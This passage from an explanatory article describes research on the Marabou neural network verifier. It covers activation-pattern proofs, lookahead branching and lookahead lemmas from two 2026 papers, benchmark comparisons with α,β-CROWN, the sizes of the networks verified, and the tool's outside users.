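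Activation patterns are another way to describe which inputs should get the same answer. Most robustness queries cover a small region around one picture. A pattern specifies which of certain ReLUs are active and which are inactive, so it covers every input that matches, including inputs that look quite different from any known picture. Divya Gopinath and colleagues noticed that, for some patterns, all matching inputs seemed to get the same prediction. Chuqin Geng and colleagues later used Marabou to prove this for particular patterns and networks.

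Other studies replaced arbitrary changes to pixels with changes that a camera might encounter. Uniform haze, for example, mixes every pixel with the same shade of grey. For a fixed picture, all the pixels then depend linearly on one number, the amount of haze, so Marabou only has to search one dimension. Changes in the weather are too complicated for a simple formula, so researchers connected an image generator to the classifier and asked whether any of the generator's pictures could change the classification.

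### Looking ahead before a split

Researchers also use Marabou to test new solver techniques. Two papers from July 2026 tested techniques in both Marabou and α,β-CROWN. Haoze Wu co-wrote both papers, and Katz and Barrett co-wrote one of them, so the tests were not independent. But results in two such different programs are better evidence for the techniques than a gain in Marabou alone.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, studied how to choose which ReLU to split. Most rules choose quickly from the current bounds, whereas lookahead branching tries several splits before choosing one. The Marabou version selects ten promising ReLUs, simulates both cases of each, adds a further split to each case, and counts how many other ReLUs the new bounds fix to a single case.

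A good split should make progress in both cases, because the solver has to finish both. If the two cases settle a and b ReLUs, the basic score is

a·b / (a + b + 1)

A split that settles nine ReLUs in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8, while one that settles five in each scores about 2.3, although both settle ten in total.

The simulation can also show that a ReLU is always active or always inactive. Suppose ReLU 8's input is at least 0.2 when ReLU 3 is inactive and at least 0.5 when ReLU 3 is active. One of these cases must apply, so ReLU 8's input is always at least 0.2 and ReLU 8 is always active. Marabou can use this fact even if it never splits on ReLU 3.

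Looking ahead takes time, so Marabou did it only on the first five levels of the search tree, where a bad choice matters most. The researchers combined the method with two existing splitting rules: BaBSR, which scores ReLUs using their bounds, and the pseudo-impact rule from DeepSoI. Each query ran on four processor cores with a 30-minute limit.

| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR alone | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact alone | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
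|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patterns (NAP) | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| Computer systems (NN4Sys) | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Digits, 20 layers of 20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| Digits, 6 layers of 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |
| Total | 2,355 | 1,192 | 1,228 | 1,174 | 1,201 |

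Davis and colleagues report up to 57 percent more solved queries, a gain they achieved on the activation pattern queries with BaBSR. Over all six benchmarks, the gain was 3 percent with BaBSR and 2 percent with pseudo-impact. The 57 percent gain also depended on the depth setting. When the researchers changed it from five to four or six, Marabou solved 36 of the pattern queries instead of 47.

Lookahead helps most on hard queries. With lookahead, one NN4Sys query took 66 seconds instead of 538, while an easy pattern query took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2, almost all of it spent looking ahead. In total, BaBSR alone solved slightly more queries than pseudo-impact, even though pseudo-impact was Marabou's leading rule.

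The existing rule in α,β-CROWN already simulates one split ahead, so lookahead improved it less. With lookahead, α,β-CROWN solved 619 of 1,072 image queries instead of 617, and its average times fell by 4 to 22 percent, depending on the benchmark.

### Collecting facts about ReLUs

In the other paper, *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) used the same kind of simulation to collect facts rather than to choose splits. Before the search begins, the solver fixes each undecided ReLU first as active and then as inactive, and quickly tightens the bounds. If one case is impossible, the ReLU must be in the other. If a case forces another ReLU to be active or inactive, the solver records this as an implication.

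For instance, it may find that whenever ReLU 3 is active, ReLU 8 is inactive, so the two can't both be active. The SAT solver CaDiCaL combines such implications, so Marabou can abandon part of the search as soon as the choices made there contradict them.

The implications also let the solver rule out more of the search when it reaches a dead end. Suppose PICID, the clause-learning version of Marabou, finds that ReLUs 3 and 7 cannot both be active while ReLU 8 is inactive. It can drop the condition on ReLU 8, which already follows from ReLU 3 being active, and record that ReLUs 3 and 7 cannot both be active. As the solver permanently fixes more ReLUs as active or inactive, it repeats the simulations to look for further implications.

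Davis and Wu compared PICID with and without these additions, on four cores with 20 minutes per query:

| Benchmark | UNSAT, before and after | SAT, before and after | Timeouts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 99 → 124 | 24 → 24 | 40 → 15 |
| MNIST digits | 102 → 137 | 27 → 29 | 122 → 85 |
| SafeNLP | 242 → 266 | 596 → 575 | 238 → 235 |

Marabou proved 84 more queries UNSAT, an increase of 19 percent, but found 19 fewer counterexamples. Davis and Wu attribute the loss on SafeNLP to chance, since the additions change the order of the search and Marabou may reach a region with a counterexample later. Running a fast attack program first, as α,β-CROWN does, might recover some of the missed counterexamples. The simulations took 19 percent of the running time on the digits, 2.6 percent on ACAS Xu and almost none on SafeNLP.

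With this technique, α,β-CROWN's UNSAT answers on four sets of image queries rose from 405 to 414, and its counterexamples stayed at 307, so the technique also helped Marabou more than it helped α,β-CROWN.

The new version has not closed the gap between Marabou and α,β-CROWN. Marabou solved 841 of the SafeNLP queries with a limit of 20 minutes per query, while α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 in the 2024 competition with a limit of 20 seconds. The new version may also lose some of PICID's main advantage, its checkable proofs. Marabou derives the implications partly from DeepPoly bounds, which PICID had avoided because they are hard to prove.

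### How large the networks are, and who the users are

Most of these networks are small by the standards of modern AI:

| Application | Inputs | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's collision avoidance | 8 | 128 |
| Sentence classifiers (SafeNLP) | 30 | 128 |
| Small-drone collision avoidance | 5 | 150 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 |
| Digits in the lookahead study | 784 | 400 to 1,536 |

Decima is unusually deep for this group, with more than 100 layers. Boeing's network has fewer than 5,000 parameters. For comparison, Davis and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN on image networks that they put at 14 to 32 million parameters. The Marabou examples show the sizes of network for which its users have obtained proofs. They are not a strict limit, as Marabou can find counterexamples in much larger networks.

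Marabou's developers took part in all three of the academic studies described in detail above, and in most of the work on pruning, repair and explanations. However, in the paper on version 2.0, Wu and colleagues cite twelve works as examples of Marabou's use by the research community, and at least ten of these share no author with that paper. Their subjects include repairing unsafe networks, detecting poisoned ones, explaining text classifiers and verifying programs that call a neural network. Marabou therefore has a modest following outside its developers' groups. Because the developers chose the list, it doesn't show how many other people tried the program and gave up.

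The distinction between insiders and outsiders is also unclear. Gopinath and Corina Păsăreanu co-wrote one of the ten works, on poisoned networks, but had earlier helped Marabou's developers with parallel solving. Liu, Cofer and Osipychev also count as outsiders, despite Zeljić's help and the shared DARPA contract.

Outside users mostly complained that they couldn't express parts of their problems in Marabou. Liu and his colleagues had to remove the tanh function and hold an angle constant, and the GE study had to replace curved regions with straight-edged ones. Marabou 2.0 added tanh and products of two variables, but it still has no constraint for sines and cosines, so an engineer working with angles would face much the same problem today.

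Network size is the other limit. Cofer expects vision networks to remain too complex for the most safety-critical aircraft functions for some time. He sees better prospects for small networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs, where formal methods could help show that there is no unintended behaviour.
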